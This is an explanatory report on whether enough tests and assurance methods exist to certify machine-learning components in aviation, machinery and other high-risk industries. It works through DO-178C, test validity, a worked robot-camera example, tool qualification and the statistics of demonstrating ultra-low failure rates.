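# Are There Enough Tests and Assurance Tools to Certify AI in High-Risk Industries?

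## What certifying an AI system involves

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. An airline may not carry passengers in a type of aircraft that no aviation authority has certified, and similar rules apply to many medical devices, machines and nuclear installations. The people who decide usually did not build the product and cannot examine every part of it, so they depend on assurance. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), defines assurance as justified confidence that people can rely on a product or service.

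Engineers have spent some forty years working out how to gain enough confidence in software to certify it, and most of their methods assume that a person wrote the software's rules. A machine-learning component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules, so it does not meet that assumption. The complaint that companies lack the tests and tools to certify AI stems from this mismatch.

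In the industries usually called high-risk (aircraft, vehicles, medical devices, machinery, nuclear plants), a failure can kill people who had no say in the design and no way to check it. Most of these industries therefore require approval before a product reaches the market, though US car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The term is broader in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, where it also covers uses in hiring, policing and the courts, where the harm is to livelihoods and rights.

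### Who answers for the model

The term "model owner" comes from banking. In April 2011 two US bank supervisors issued guidance on the losses a bank can suffer from a wrong or misused model. People usually cite the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) by its number, SR 11-7. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC (2024), publishes the same text. Under the guidance, the model owner, normally a business unit of the bank, has "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" and must ensure that the model is validated and approved.

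A bank that buys a model from a vendor is still supposed to ask for development evidence, test results and known limitations, and then validate its own use of the model. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank has to rely more on sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs and watching the output) and on comparison with other models. It should also have a plan in case the vendor goes out of business.

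The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, drops the phrase "model owner" and refers more loosely to the individuals responsible for key activities. It sets no enforceable standards, and it excludes generative and agentic AI (roughly, systems that produce text or images and systems that carry out tasks on their own) as too new and fast-moving.

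The term "model owner" is still useful outside banks, where it means the organisation answerable for an AI model in a given use, whether it built the model or bought it. The AI Act instead distinguishes providers, which develop or commission an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use a system under their own authority. A model owner may be either. For example, a hospital that buys a high-risk diagnostic system is a deployer, but it becomes a provider if it substantially modifies the system or resells it under the hospital's name. The model owner's position is most difficult with a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which is built for many uses and often comes from an outside developer, so the model owner may never see the training data.

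People in this debate use several other terms loosely. A test runs the system and compares the result with a stated criterion. A method is the procedure for producing evidence, such as the rule for choosing test pictures and computing an error rate from them. A tool is the software or equipment that carries out the method. British policy documents use "assurance tool" more broadly. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) gives as examples a government self-assessment for companies and a dashboard that compiles compliance reports. Neither runs a model and checks its output, so a count of assurance tools can include some that don't test AI systems.

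A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) describes the more general "assurance case" in much the same way. According to an earlier report from Rushby's institute, SRI International, the new element is the argument for why the evidence supports the conclusion, since standards essentially specify only which evidence to produce.

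### The chain for conventional software

Aviation has the most developed procedure for certifying software. Its central document is DO-178C, which the US standards association RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE. The first version appeared in 1982, a complete rewrite followed in 1992, and the current version dates from December 2011.

DO-178C is a means of compliance, a method that a regulator accepts as showing that an applicant has met a rule, and is not itself law. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position. Under its *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart of the FAA document, an applicant may propose an alternative if it gives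 an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it for that product. In principle, then, a company with a learned component can propose another method if it can persuade the agency to accept it.

Well before anyone writes code, engineers carry out a functional hazard analysis of the aircraft. They list each function, ask how it could fail and grade the severity of the worst result. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) work through an invented example of an aircraft that lands by camera. They grade an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic and allow it once in a billion approaches. They grade a failure to detect the runway as major and allow it once in ten thousand.

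The severity of the failure determines the integrity level, which is the degree of rigour required. In aviation, the levels run from E, the least rigorous, to A, the most. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, spelled out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit and showed that each level builds on the one below.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the applicant must show |
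|---|---|---|
| E | None | Nothing |
| D | Minor | High-level software requirements match the system requirements, and the program meets them on the actual computer |
| C | Major | As for D, plus low-level requirements and source code that match the level above, and statement coverage |
| B | Hazardous | As for C, plus decision coverage, with independent checking of many objectives |
| A | Catastrophic | As for B, plus modified condition/decision coverage and more independent checking |

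Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, counts 62 objectives at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A. Holloway and Graydon found that everything Level A adds to Level B concerns confidence in the evidence.

High-level software requirements, low-level requirements and source code sit below the system requirements. At the top level, every item must trace in both directions, from each requirement down to code and a test, and from each piece of code back up to a requirement. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, stresses the backward direction, because code counts against the applicant if nobody can produce a requirement for it, even if it works perfectly.

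Testers derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) explains that this structural coverage analysis checks whether the tests are adequate and, if they are not, shows where to refine them. A line that no test reaches may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

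LDRA, another vendor, distinguishes the grades of coverage. For example, an instruction might permit reverse thrust if the wheels carry weight and the throttle is idle. One run in which both conditions hold is enough for statement coverage, because it executes every statement. Decision coverage also needs a run in which the software refuses permission. For modified condition/decision coverage, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three runs: one with both conditions true, one with only the throttle condition false, and one with only the wheel condition false.

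After a modification, the FAA expects the applicant to do a change impact analysis, which identifies what the change affects and what needs to be verified again.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that investigators have not attributed any recorded crash of a commercial aircraft to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178C. That record is impressive, but as Holloway and Graydon point out, the standard supports a conclusion about correctness, and correct software is safe only if a separate safety process has put everything needed for safety into the requirements. A count of software failures therefore leaves out cases like the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to wrong readings from a single sensor, much as its designers had specified.

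Holloway and Graydon also found that, for many objectives, neither the guidance nor its supporting documents explain why meeting them should be enough. Confidence that it is enough comes from engineering judgement and the track record. Conventional certification has no proof that its evidence is sufficient, which is the same gap that critics fault in AI certification.

### Where a learned component breaks the chain

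The first steps of certification stay the same. Durand and colleagues run the usual hazard analysis and assign the learned function a level and a permitted failure rate, as they would for any other function. In their design, the network finds the runway but never moves the controls. Conventional software limits the network's output and acts as a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks a component during use and triggers a safe response when it detects a problem.

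The difficulties begin with the requirements. An engineer can write "detect the runway" but cannot specify which arrangements of pixels make up a runway, which is largely why developers use machine learning. In supervised learning, they supply labelled examples, such as pictures with the runway marked, and an algorithm infers a function from them. These examples replace detailed requirements, so whoever reviews the requirements now has to check a data set for wrong labels and missing cases. Reviewers can identify missing cases only by comparing the data with the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system should work, such as locations, weather and times of day. The FAA (2024), in slides for an advisory committee, acknowledges that traditional software assurance covers neither these data sets nor the learning process.

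Tracing also fails because, as Durand and colleagues explain, a model of this kind often has millions of parameters and uses different subsets of them for different inputs, so nobody can follow the effect of a single one. The parameter values do not come from physics or from a requirement, and people cannot read the representations that the intermediate layers build up. The rule against extraneous code is also hard to enforce, since no reviewer can point to a parameter and show that it serves no requirement.

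Structural coverage is too easy to achieve with a neural network. The code that runs the network is a fairly short program that multiplies and adds numbers from a very large table, and processing a single picture executes almost all of it. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers in the table, so a tester learns almost nothing from near-complete coverage, and an independent reviewer learns no more from reading the code.

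The remaining option is to observe how the component behaves, which depends on the data. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial Level D assessment of a detector intended to help surveillance aircraft spot military and civilian vehicles. Several problems emerged that nobody could have found by reading code. Some of the data lacked details of lighting or weather, and the detector performed worse with noise and changing surroundings. Monitoring later found vehicles and conditions that the data had not represented.

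The last difference from certifying ordinary software is in how changes are verified. With ordinary software, a change impact analysis can confine new verification work to the parts that the change affects. Retraining can shift every parameter at once, so there may be no unaffected part to exempt. Agogino and colleagues therefore treat a retrained network as a new model that replaces the old one. Sridhar and colleagues gave their own system a lower rating because they had no structured procedure for updates after certification. All these proposals exclude models that keep learning in service. According to Durand and colleagues, such learning would mean operating with an unverified model.

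Non-determinism, meaning different outputs from the same input, deserves less weight as an obstacle than it often gets. Zietsman attributes much of the breakdown to it, and it does occur in language models that choose their words partly by chance. But a fixed vision network ordinarily gives the same answer to the same picture every time, and Durand and colleagues consider only models of that sort. The harder problem is that a right answer on one picture does not guarantee a right answer on another that looks almost the same.

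### Certificates for products, organisations and people

A model owner who cannot get a product through this process may still obtain other kinds of certificate. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. An auditor checks that an organisation has policies, roles, risk assessments and procedures for developing or using AI, and that it follows them. The certificate shows that a supplier of vision software manages its AI work in an orderly way, but a maker of industrial presses cannot learn from it whether the software will detect a hand under the ram.

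People can hold certificates too. Groves and colleagues reserve the word "certification" for the recognition of a professional's competence, usually after training and an examination, and use "accreditation" for an official check on the organisations that provide assurance. *Mind the Gap*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), uses "assurance" for products, services, organisations and professionals alike. This loose usage helps explain why buyers mistake one kind of certificate for another. A qualified engineer in a certified company can still deliver a product that no aviation authority would approve. Some of the 15 practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed doubted that certifying people would make even assurance practice consistent.

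The distinction between certifying a process and certifying a product is somewhat less clear under DO-178C, because many of its objectives concern how developers work. But those objectives apply to the work on one particular piece of software, and the authority's decision is about that software in a particular aircraft.

### The shortage claim and its rivals

People who say that the tools are missing may mean that a method does not exist, is unproven, is unrecognised or is out of a company's reach, and each problem needs a different remedy.

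For some, the science itself is missing. In *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, a talk from NASA's Langley Research Center, Neogi (2025) argued that being unable to establish appropriate assurance for learned components makes development uneconomic, delays adoption and leaves risks that nobody can manage. Neogi's key question was what would count as sufficient evidence that such a component meets its requirements. Agogino and colleagues describe many kinds of relevant evidence, and tools that produce some of them, but they also leave open how much evidence is enough at a given level of criticality. This gap is more serious than a missing tool, since a company could own a tool for every item on the list and still not know when it had enough evidence.

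Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, write that "The regulatory architecture is in place; the verification instrument is not." Their own paper partly undercuts this claim, because it presents the methods it offers as established and claims no new algorithm. The methods are two statistical procedures, RoMA and gRoMA, that estimate how often small random disturbances of the input make a network misclassify. Levy helped develop them. The paper adds a proposal that a public authority first set a tolerable failure probability, so that a result can count as a pass or a fail. If that is right, regulators lack a failure probability they are prepared to defend at least as much as they lack a way of measuring it.

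Durand and colleagues blame the slow adoption of machine learning in cars and aircraft largely on lagging regulation and the absence of standardised certification policies, which comes close to saying that the methods exist but recognition is missing. Two of the three worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, and companies seeking certification tend to find the evidence sufficient sooner than assessors do. Qualified assessors may also be lacking. According to CISAC, the criteria for accrediting outside auditors are still evolving, and Groves and colleagues describe the whole field as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

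A more conservative camp would adapt existing standards. One NASA presentation proposes careful modifications to the industry's standards for system development and safety assessment, though it concedes that it is unclear whether any path to certification exists for AI-enabled systems. Sridhar and colleagues keep DO-178C for the ordinary parts of the system, add one layer of checks for the learned part and another for its human users, and combine the results into a weighted score out of 100, where anything under 60 is insufficient. Good paperwork can therefore make up for poor robustness, which may be tolerable at Level D, where the worst outcome is minor, but would be hard to defend at Level A.

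Zietsman proposes applying the old discipline to the written instructions that govern an AI system, such as a language model's standing prompt. Each document would have to state how people can verify its claims and when it expires. This is feasible because people can read instructions more easily than a model's parameters. However, a complete set of instructions is not evidence that the model will follow them.

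Finally, some hold that certain uses should not be certified at all. The AI Act, as Levy and Perl note, has a tier of prohibited practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. Legislators banned these practices because they objected to the uses themselves, so better test results would not make them legal. Applicants for ordinary certification can be refused for a different reason, which is that they cannot show what the certification level requires. If nobody can produce convincing evidence that a learned component will keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours, the procedure is meant to keep the component out of that function, and the lack of a tool to produce such evidence is not necessarily a defect that needs fixing.

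## How to judge a claim that tools are missing

Nobody can check a claim that tools are missing until the person making it names a product and a requirement. Suppose a company wants to replace the fence around an industrial robot with an overhead camera and a learned model that recognises people, so that the arm stops whenever somebody comes near. An assessor turns the company away, and the company complains to its government that "there are no tools to certify this". That may be true, but the company hasn't said what "this" is or what the assessor found lacking.

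To judge the complaint, one has to pin down the system and how safe it must be, find out which kind of gap stands in the way, and weigh the support for the claim, including who makes it. These criteria are home-made, and no regulator or standards body groups the gaps in quite this way. European law comes close in one place. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), better known as the Machinery Regulation, has a strict list of high-risk product categories. It gives "a lack of harmonised standards" and uncertainty in risk assessment methods as separate grounds for putting a category on that list. (A harmonised standard is a European standard that creates a legal presumption of compliance for anyone who follows it.)

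### Which robot, and how safe

The system is everything from the lens to the brakes. Even if the model recognises a worker in time, the arm might still hit the worker because a heavy load makes it slower to stop. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more generally that even a well-run evaluation of a model is not enough to prevent harm, because harm comes from how technical parts, people and organisations interact.

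The function matters just as much. Under the European Union's regulation, a protective device must keep people away from moving parts, and the failure of any one of its components must stop the machine or keep it from starting. Assessors already certify equipment that does this. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the robot stops as soon as anyone enters a fixed zone. This is safe but very cautious, and it uses up floor space and working time. So the company already has a way to certify a robot that stops for people. Its complaint is narrower, because it wants approval for a learned model that does the job with fewer stops.

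The operational design domain might be one indoor work area with ordinary lighting and adults in work clothes. The company would have to decide whether the domain includes two people at once, or someone kneeling to pick up a dropped part.

Robot makers commonly express the integrity level using ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions from performance level a to e. Makers of collaborative robots usually aim for level d, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) mentions a parallel scale in IEC 62061, so anyone making the claim should name the scale they use.

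Several parties set the acceptance threshold. A standards committee fixed the range for level d, but each installation's risk assessment determines whether level d is the right one. According to *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), engineers also have to enlarge the minimum distances in the robot standard ISO 10218-2 to suit each installation's sensors and risk analysis. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the threshold. In their worked example, a car's emergency brake, they borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. That is a thousand times stricter than the limit for level d, so a method that is adequate for the robot could be useless for the brake.

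### Four kinds of gap

Once the company has specified all this, "there are no tools to certify this" can still mean four different things.

| Gap | What the claim means for the robot | What would refute it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Nobody knows a procedure that could show the camera misses people rarely enough | One method that produces the required evidence | Research |
| Validity | A procedure gives a failure rate, but nobody has shown that the rate holds on a factory floor | A field comparison in which it held | Trials in working factories |
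| Acceptance | The procedure is sound, but no standard or regulator recognises it | A standard that includes it, or an approval that relied on it | A new standard, or a decision on the individual case |
| Access | Assessors accept the procedure, but this company lacks the data, staff, money or assessor to use it | An affordable offer from a supplier or assessor | Better contracts, funding, shared test sites, more assessors |

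The existence claim is the boldest of the four and the easiest to refute. Thumm and colleagues built a system close to the hypothetical robot. Their software estimates the positions of 13 joints in a person's body from camera images and predicts where each will be over the next 0.4 seconds. It then draws a sphere around each predicted position. The team made the spheres large enough to contain the true position in 99.99% of cases, using conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that compares a model's predictions with recordings held back from training. A separate program lets the robot arm continue only if it can stop completely without touching the space the person might occupy.

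They then estimated the rate of dangerous failures:

failures per hour = safety checks per hour × chance that a prediction fails × chance that a failed prediction leads to an undetected collision

The program checks the arm's path every four milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. In the test recordings, about 1.3% of predictions failed, meaning that at least one joint left its sphere. Thumm and colleagues replayed these failures at random positions around a simulated robot 265 billion times, and four of the replays ended in a collision that the program had ruled out. After allowing for statistical uncertainty, they put the rate at no more than 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just inside the limit for level d.

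A method for producing this kind of number therefore exists. Whether the number can be trusted is a question of validity.

### What makes a test valid

A valid test measures the property people want to know, gives repeatable results and predicts behaviour in use. Much of the theory comes from psychology, where researchers had to work out what exam scores mean. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's skill with AI, explains that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. A camera test could therefore be valid for one factory but not for another.

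That paper also describes two ways a test can measure the wrong property. The test can leave out part of the property, for example if everyone in the robot's test pictures is standing upright. The score can also depend on something else, so if everyone in the pictures wears an orange vest, the model may score well by detecting vests.

Levy and Perl's procedure has a similar weakness if someone uses it to judge whether a camera detects people. It disturbs only pictures that the model already classifies correctly. A model that never recognises a kneeling worker isn't penalised, because those pictures never enter the sample. The procedure measures how stable the right answers are, but the company also needs to know how often the model is wrong on undisturbed pictures.

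Running a fixed network twice on the same recording is a trivial check of repeatability. A better check is to have a second laboratory make new recordings under the same instructions and see whether it finds a similar failure rate. Even then, a score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out about hiring software.

The hardest part is showing that a score predicts performance in real deployment, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive validity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that the evidence must cover the people, circumstances, periods and workflows in which the system will operate, and that accuracy alone can't replace it.

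By that standard the robot result is still weak. Thumm and colleagues are careful to say that their failure rate applies to their test distribution, and that distribution is narrow:

- All the test recordings show the same person.
- The team removed recordings in which any part of the body moved faster than two metres per second, because the relevant safety standard assumes that nobody moves faster.
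- They assumed that exactly one person is in view throughout, and left people entering and leaving to future work. The hypothetical camera is there precisely for people who enter.
- The recordings came from a pair of fixed cameras, while the demonstration on a real robot used a different kind of camera that measures depth.

The robot always stopped in time in that demonstration, but a laboratory demonstration cannot establish a failure rate below one in a million hours. The company could learn more by running its camera in working factories alongside a conventional laser scanner, with the scanner controlling the robot. Every approach that the scanner detected and the camera missed would be evidence against the predicted failure rate.

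### Acceptance and access

A low failure rate would not be enough for level d, because ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable control architecture, the ability to detect internal faults, and protection against a single cause disabling several parts at once. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their system has only one channel and so can't meet the standard's fault-tolerant categories by itself. This is a shortcoming of the design, though it is easy to mistake for an acceptance gap. A new test would not fix it, though a second, independent sensor could help.

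There is also an acceptance gap, though it is smaller than it sounds. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August briefing from a French organisation that follows workplace risks, reports that the regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has no harmonised standards on AI yet. Its safety requirements still apply, and until such standards exist manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act where these cover the same requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must carry out risk assessments based on current technical standards. Without a harmonised standard, a manufacturer loses a legal shortcut but can still present its own evidence.

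The company may have to present that evidence to a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), outside assessment is compulsory for machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether a model that nobody changes after training counts as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that most machine-learning components do count, because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek would gain business from that reading, but it could still be right. The robot company can test its own claim by asking a notified body in writing what evidence it would accept for this installation. A reasoned refusal would support the claim much better than a general complaint about missing standards.

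Access depends on the company's own circumstances. If it bought the model from a vendor, it may have no training data, and it would need new recordings with accurately marked body positions and someone who understands the statistics. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) observes that organisations without their own evaluators rely on ready-made tools, which rarely address the questions they care about. A company short of staff might therefore buy a general accuracy score for its camera and end up with an invalid test as well.

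### Tools that need approval themselves

An assessor must also be able to trust the software that produces the evidence. Aviation handles this through tool qualification under the standard DO-330, which the FAA recognises as an acceptable method. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, states the principle that a tool should be at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces.

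According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Even a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, usually doesn't need it, because engineers test the resulting program.

The required rigour depends on what an error in the tool could do. A tool that writes code for the most critical aircraft software has to meet 76 objectives if nobody reviews that code. Most tools only check things, so they can miss an error but not introduce one, and they have to meet 14. Pothon notes that a user can meet those 14 without information from the vendor about how the tool was built. The requirements are stricter if the software is critical and the applicant also uses a tool's result to skip other checks.

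Qualification covers a tool only for a particular system and use. Users must show that it works in their own environment, and a new version requires a change impact analysis. Zietsman notes that an applicant who wants to reuse an earlier qualification must prove that the context is equivalent.

DO-330 does not govern factory robots, but it was written so that other industries could adopt it, and its reasoning applies easily here. Suppose the company uses a program to mark the people in its test recordings. If staff check every mark, the program needs no special trust. If nobody checks, and the program misses kneeling workers as the camera does, the test will report no misses. If the company also uses the program to label training pictures, its errors can get into the product itself, so by DO-330's reasoning the program would need stricter treatment.

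Drone developers have complained that these rules limit the tools they can use. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replied that DO-330 looks more daunting than it is and that many vendors sell qualification packages. The forum is a user group of the two organisations that publish the standard, so its reply is likely to be somewhat optimistic. *ESBMC* (2026) gives the complaint more support. It surveys the development of a tool that checks mathematically whether programs have certain errors, and it identifies DO-330 qualification as the most significant work remaining before the tool is ready for certification. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need to be qualified again. The tool works and an applicant could use it today, but somebody would still have to verify its output.

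### Who makes the claim, and after what search

Claims about missing tools often come from people who would benefit if others believed them. In *Why AI assurance will continue to fail unless we start to think*, an article on the website of the British trade association techUK, the firm Synoptix lists the "non-validity of conventional test procedures" among AI's technical gaps. The article doesn't describe any test that failed or any search for a better one, and it then recommends the features of Synoptix's preferred approach. Researchers have a milder incentive of the same kind, because papers and grant applications usually have to identify a gap.

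Regulated companies may want more time. The European Parliament voted to postpone the AI Act's high-risk obligations so that standards would be ready, so a lot can depend on a claim of shortage. According to a government note on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website, industry welcomed the wider package of changes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the part that removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements, because workers can die if a safety component fails. Each side has something to gain, which is a reason to ask for evidence but not to dismiss the claim.

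People who claim that tools are missing often cite a search that found nothing. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a tool if one existed. Suppose that, before the search, there seems to be a 50% chance that a suitable tool exists. If the search would find an existing tool nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9%. If it would succeed only one time in five, the probability falls only to about 44%.

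A reader can't tell these two searches apart unless the searcher reports where they looked, which terms they used, the latest date they covered, and what they counted as a tool. Someone who searched for "AI certification tools" could easily miss the paper by Thumm and colleagues, which presents a robotics method but has a title about uncertainty guarantees. A search that ended in 2025 would certainly have missed it. Reviews of tool catalogues have the same limitation.

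Readers can also ask what finding would change the speaker's mind. Levy and Perl say their methods are established but industry has not adopted them, so much of the gap they describe is in validity and acceptance.

### Two objections

The robot company can't prove that no suitable method exists anywhere, and it would be unfair to demand that. But it can describe a reasonable search, and anyone who disagrees then only has to name one method that works. This difficulty mostly doesn't arise for claims about acceptance and access, because the company can produce a refusal from an assessor, a price quotation or a vendor's letter declining to share data. The company still has to show that the robot is safe, even if it is completely right about the missing tools.

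It matters which kind of gap is present, even though a gap anywhere in the chain can stop certification. For the company the result is often the same, since the fence stays up whether the problem is the statistics or the assessor's waiting list. But some apparent gaps, such as the missing machinery standards, do not stop certification at all. For those that do, the wrong remedy wastes money or makes things worse. More research, for example, will not shorten the waiting list. Writing the robot test into a standard today would close the acceptance gap, but the test recordings include only one person and nobody walking into view. Assessors could then begin approving cameras based on a number that nobody had checked in a factory.

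## What theory says testing and proof can show

Before running any tests, an engineer can work out how much testing a claim needs. The robot company from the previous section wants to show that its camera fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, and for some aircraft functions the limit is once in a billion hours. In both cases, a short calculation gives the amount of testing needed, and it applies to any system, whether or not it uses machine learning.

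### How many trials without a failure

Say that a system fails with probability p on each trial. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and, if the trials are independent, through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n successes wants to exclude the possibility that the true failure probability is p or worse and the system was merely lucky. To have confidence C, the tester needs so many trials that a system this bad would survive them all with a probability of only 1 − C:

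(1 − p)^n = 1 − C, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, the numerator is about −3. For small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is roughly 3/p. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 3,000. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of running a single copy.

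These figures assume that the system never fails during the test. If it fails once, the tester has to calculate the probability that a system with failure probability p would fail at most once in n trials, which is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). For p = 0.001, this probability falls to 5% after about 4,740 trials, so one failure makes the test more than 50% longer.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to self-driving cars. In the United States, about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.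 Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would support a similar claim about injuries.

The number of trials needed depends less on the confidence level than on the failure rate. For p = 0.001, 99% confidence takes about 4,600 trials and 50% confidence takes about 700. Kalra and Paddock mention that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence when they test components.

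### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, come from real use, and all run on one unchanged system. Learned components make each condition hard to meet.

Trials must be independent to count separately. The program that Thumm and colleagues built checks the robot's path 900,000 times an hour, but an hour of operation provides far fewer than 900,000 independent trials. Pictures taken a few milliseconds apart are almost identical, and a fixed network that misses a worker in one will probably miss the same worker in the next. Counting each person's approach to the robot as one trial is better, but it can still overstate the evidence. If 30 workers each walk up 100 times, and the camera's failures depend entirely on who is walking, the tester has 30 independent trials, not 3,000. Thirty successes would show only that the camera misses fewer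 than about one worker in ten.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. The tester therefore has to know the environment. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider some interactions between operating conditions, such as those that depend on the weather, almost impossible to define in advance. They propose to build the operational design domain from recorded data by drawing a region around the recorded conditions. Repeated recordings of the same condition don't alter the region, so it shows which conditions can occur but not how often, which a tester also needs to know.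 If workers kneel in 1% of the test recordings but 10% of the time in the factory, the measured failure rate will be wrong even though kneeling is inside the domain.

The last condition, an unchanged system, conflicts with any developer's wish to fix the system after a failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is apparently to run the software for a long time afterwards. After a neural network is retrained, the count goes back to zero unless the developer has another argument that the new network is at least as good as the old one.

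### Two arguments from 1993

Engineers applied this reasoning to ordinary flight software long before anyone tried to certify neural networks. Two papers from 1993 remain the standard references.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. A tester would expect to wait 10 billion hours for the first failure, or 114 years if 10,000 copies ran at once. Butler and Finelli then examined the obvious ways to avoid such a long test.

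One approach is to extrapolate from debugging. Programs become more reliable as programmers remove bugs, so perhaps the trend can show when a program is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the line, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and waiting for the last of them to appear would take 340,000 years.

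Another is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of the program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers also can't establish that very reliable versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

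Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by treating confidence as a degree of belief that evidence can change. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure, they should expect it to survive another s hours with probability t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving another million. An assessor who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that the program will probably last a million must have believed it almost as strongly before the test began.

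Littlewood and Strigini thought the limit of one in a billion was reasonable. By their estimate, a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### Prior evidence, simulation and lower targets

If the test can contribute so little, an assessor could also consider other evidence, such as the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave one chance in 12 that the next product falls short. They found that combining a good record with a long test is better than having only one of them, but not dramatically better.

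In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on a different kind of prior belief, the probability that a program contains no faults. Proofs and careful reviews bear directly on that probability. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues also expect expert judgement to keep an important role, because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. An argument based on the probability of having no faults provides little support for a learned detector, because everyone involved knows that the detector makes mistakes and only the rate of dangerous ones is in doubt.

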